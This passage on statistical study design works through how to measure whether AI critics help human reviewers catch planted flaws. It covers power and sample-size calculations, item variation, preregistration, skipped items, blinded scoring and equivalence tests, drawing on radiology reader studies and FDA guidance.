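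Those designs compared different kinds of item, such as nouns and verbs, so each condition had to use different items. Studies of critics can avoid much of the problem by using the same items in both conditions, so that an easy item raises the catch rate equally in both. But the critic's benefit will still vary from item to item. For example, if a critic mentions half of all flaws, and raises the catch rate by 45 percentage points for those but lowers it by 15 points for the rest, the average gain is 15 points and the standard deviation across flaws is 30.

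A study with 20 of these flaws might find a gain of 15 points, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 25.5 if the analysis treats the flaws as fixed. But the choice of flaws adds a standard error of 30 / √20 = 6.7 points. Including it widens the interval to roughly −2 to 32, so the result is no longer statistically significant. *Human-AI Complementarity* also had no random effect for sentences in its main comparison of the kinds of help, so its p-values strictly apply only to the sentences it used.

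### How many reviewers and items

The power of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. To tell 40% from 55% with 80% power at the 5% level, each arm needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 170

independent judgements. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

If each reviewer judges 20 items, and judgements by the same reviewer correlate at 0.2, the researchers must multiply the sample size calculated for independent judgements by a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. They then need about 816 judgements per arm. This requires 41 reviewers per arm, or 82 in total.

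With a within-reviewer design, each person could judge ten items with the critic and ten without. Their general skill then cancels out. Even if the critic's benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the study needs only

(0.4875 × 0.8 / 10 + 0.15²) × 2.8² / 0.15² ≈ 21.4,

or 22 reviewers, where 0.4875 is the sum in brackets in the first calculation. This assumes that reviewers carry nothing over from one condition to the other.

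Neither total includes variation between items, and both would be larger if they did. The table adds this variation for the critic from the previous example, whose benefit has a standard deviation of 30 points across flaws. The flaws are spread evenly over reviewers and conditions, and each reviewer still judges 20 flaws.

| Different flawed items in the study | Reviewers in all, one condition each | Reviewers in all, both conditions |
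|---|---|---|
| Item variation ignored | 82 | 22 |
| 200 | 98 | 26 |
| 120 | 112 | 30 |
| 60 | 172 | 46 |
| 40 | 380 | 100 |
| 30 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The study needs a standard error of at most 15 / 2.8 = 5.4 points, but with 30 items, the choice of items alone contributes 5.5 points. Writing more flaws can therefore be a better use of money than recruiting more people.

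A study can also have too few reviewers for any number of items to make up for it. For the MRI comparison, Hillis and Schartz calculated that a study with five readers would need 213 patients, but with three readers even 2,000 would not be enough. The five-reader study would need only 166 patients if its conclusions applied only to those patients, and 126 if they applied only to those five readers. Even so, medical studies often have few readers. A review of them, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, found a median of six.

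To plan for variation between readers and between cases, Hillis and Schartz recommend estimating it from a pilot or a similar earlier study.

These totals are for flawed items only. To detect a rise in false alarms from 10% to 15%, a study would need about 680 independent judgements of sound items per arm, four times as many as for the hit rate. A study large enough to measure hits may therefore miss a real rise in false alarms.

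### Choosing the main outcome in advance

Researchers who measure hits, false alarms, ratings and time can usually find something that improved. They should therefore preregister one main outcome, the main comparison, the statistical model, the sample size and the rules for excluding people. The FDA likewise wants companies to choose their outcome measures and scoring method before the evaluation begins.

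The FDA generally recommends a main outcome that doesn't depend on the reader's threshold for calling a case diseased, such as the area under the ROC curve. This area is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. The FDA also recommends reporting hit and false-alarm rates, based on the reader's explicit decisions. Reviewers of code or papers could provide the data for both kinds of measure by first answering whether an item is flawed and then rating how sure they are.

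Testing many conditions makes false positives more likely. If nine kinds of help all have no effect, and a study makes nine independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Comparisons that share an unassisted group aren't fully independent, but adding more of them still raises the chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% threshold by nine keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, but requires about two-thirds more judgements per arm for the same power. Naming one main comparison and treating the rest as exploratory avoids the need for these extra judgements.

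### Dropouts and skipped items

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. If impatient people quit the assisted condition because they dislike reading critiques, the people who stay will be more diligent than the unassisted group. Researchers should report how many people left each condition and when, and keep everyone's completed judgements in the condition they were assigned to.

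Skipped items can make assistance look helpful when it isn't. Suppose assisted and unassisted reviewers each receive 100 flawed items and catch 50, but the assisted reviewers skip ten hard ones. Their hit rate is 56% of the items they judged, but 50% of the items they received, the same as the unassisted group's. The main analysis should therefore use all the items received and count a skipped flawed item as a miss, because the reviewer didn't report the flaw. Counting a skip as an error would be harsher on sound items, so researchers need to settle that rule in advance too. *Human-AI Complementarity* scored "can't confidently assess" as wrong for every sentence.

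### Hiding the condition from scorers

In radiology, software can sometimes score a reader by checking whether their mark overlaps the known lesion. When reviewers comment on code, a person has to decide whether "the refund logic looks odd" counts as catching a bug that makes the program ignore refunds. A scorer who hopes the AI critic works may accept this comment from an assisted reviewer and reject it from an unassisted one.

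Scorers, like the experts who judge unlisted flaws, therefore shouldn't know which reviewers had the critic. Two people should score a share of the reports independently so that the researchers can report how often the two agree. After scoring, the researchers can ask the scorers to guess each reviewer's condition. If there are two equal groups and the scorers guess correctly much more than half the time, the wording of the reports revealed the condition. The analyst can also work with groups labelled X and Y until the statistical model is final.

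### Publishing items and judgements

Researchers should publish one row for each judgement, with codes for the reviewer and item, the condition, the order, the time taken, the answer and whether the critic had mentioned the flaw. Others can then refit the model with random effects for items, or use the data to plan their own studies. They can't do this with only averages and error bars, and error bars are easy to misread, such as the one-standard-error ranges in OpenAI's summary experiment.

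Publishing the items lets others check whether the planted flaws are real, but developers may then train new critics on them. The FDA discourages companies from repeatedly testing software on the same cases. If companies do reuse cases, it recommends that they limit how often and keep the cases away from the software's developers. A research group could publish most of its items and hold back a random sample for testing later critics.

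### When the difference isn't significant

A non-significant result doesn't show that assistance has no effect. In the MRI data that Hillis and Schartz used as a pilot, five radiologists' area under the curve was 0.044 higher with one kind of scan than with the other (p = 0.052). The 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.088. If a difference of 0.08 would matter to patients, the results are consistent with both an important difference between the scans and almost none.

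To show that a critic makes no important difference, researchers have to say in advance how large a difference would be important. If they choose an equivalence margin of five percentage points, they can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a harm of five points and one against a benefit of five. An interval from −3 to +4 would support equivalence, but one from −1 to +9 would not, even though the difference isn't statistically significant.

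Sometimes only one direction matters, for example when a company wants to know whether shorter critiques are not much worse than long ones. A non-inferiority test then checks only that the new version isn't worse by more than the margin.

Demonstrating equivalence takes much more data than most studies of critics collect. If the true detection rate is 40% in both groups, showing with 80% power that their rates differ by less than five percentage points takes about 1,640 independent judgements per arm. With 20 items per reviewer and the same correlation of 0.2, the study needs roughly 395 reviewers per arm, before allowing for variation between items.
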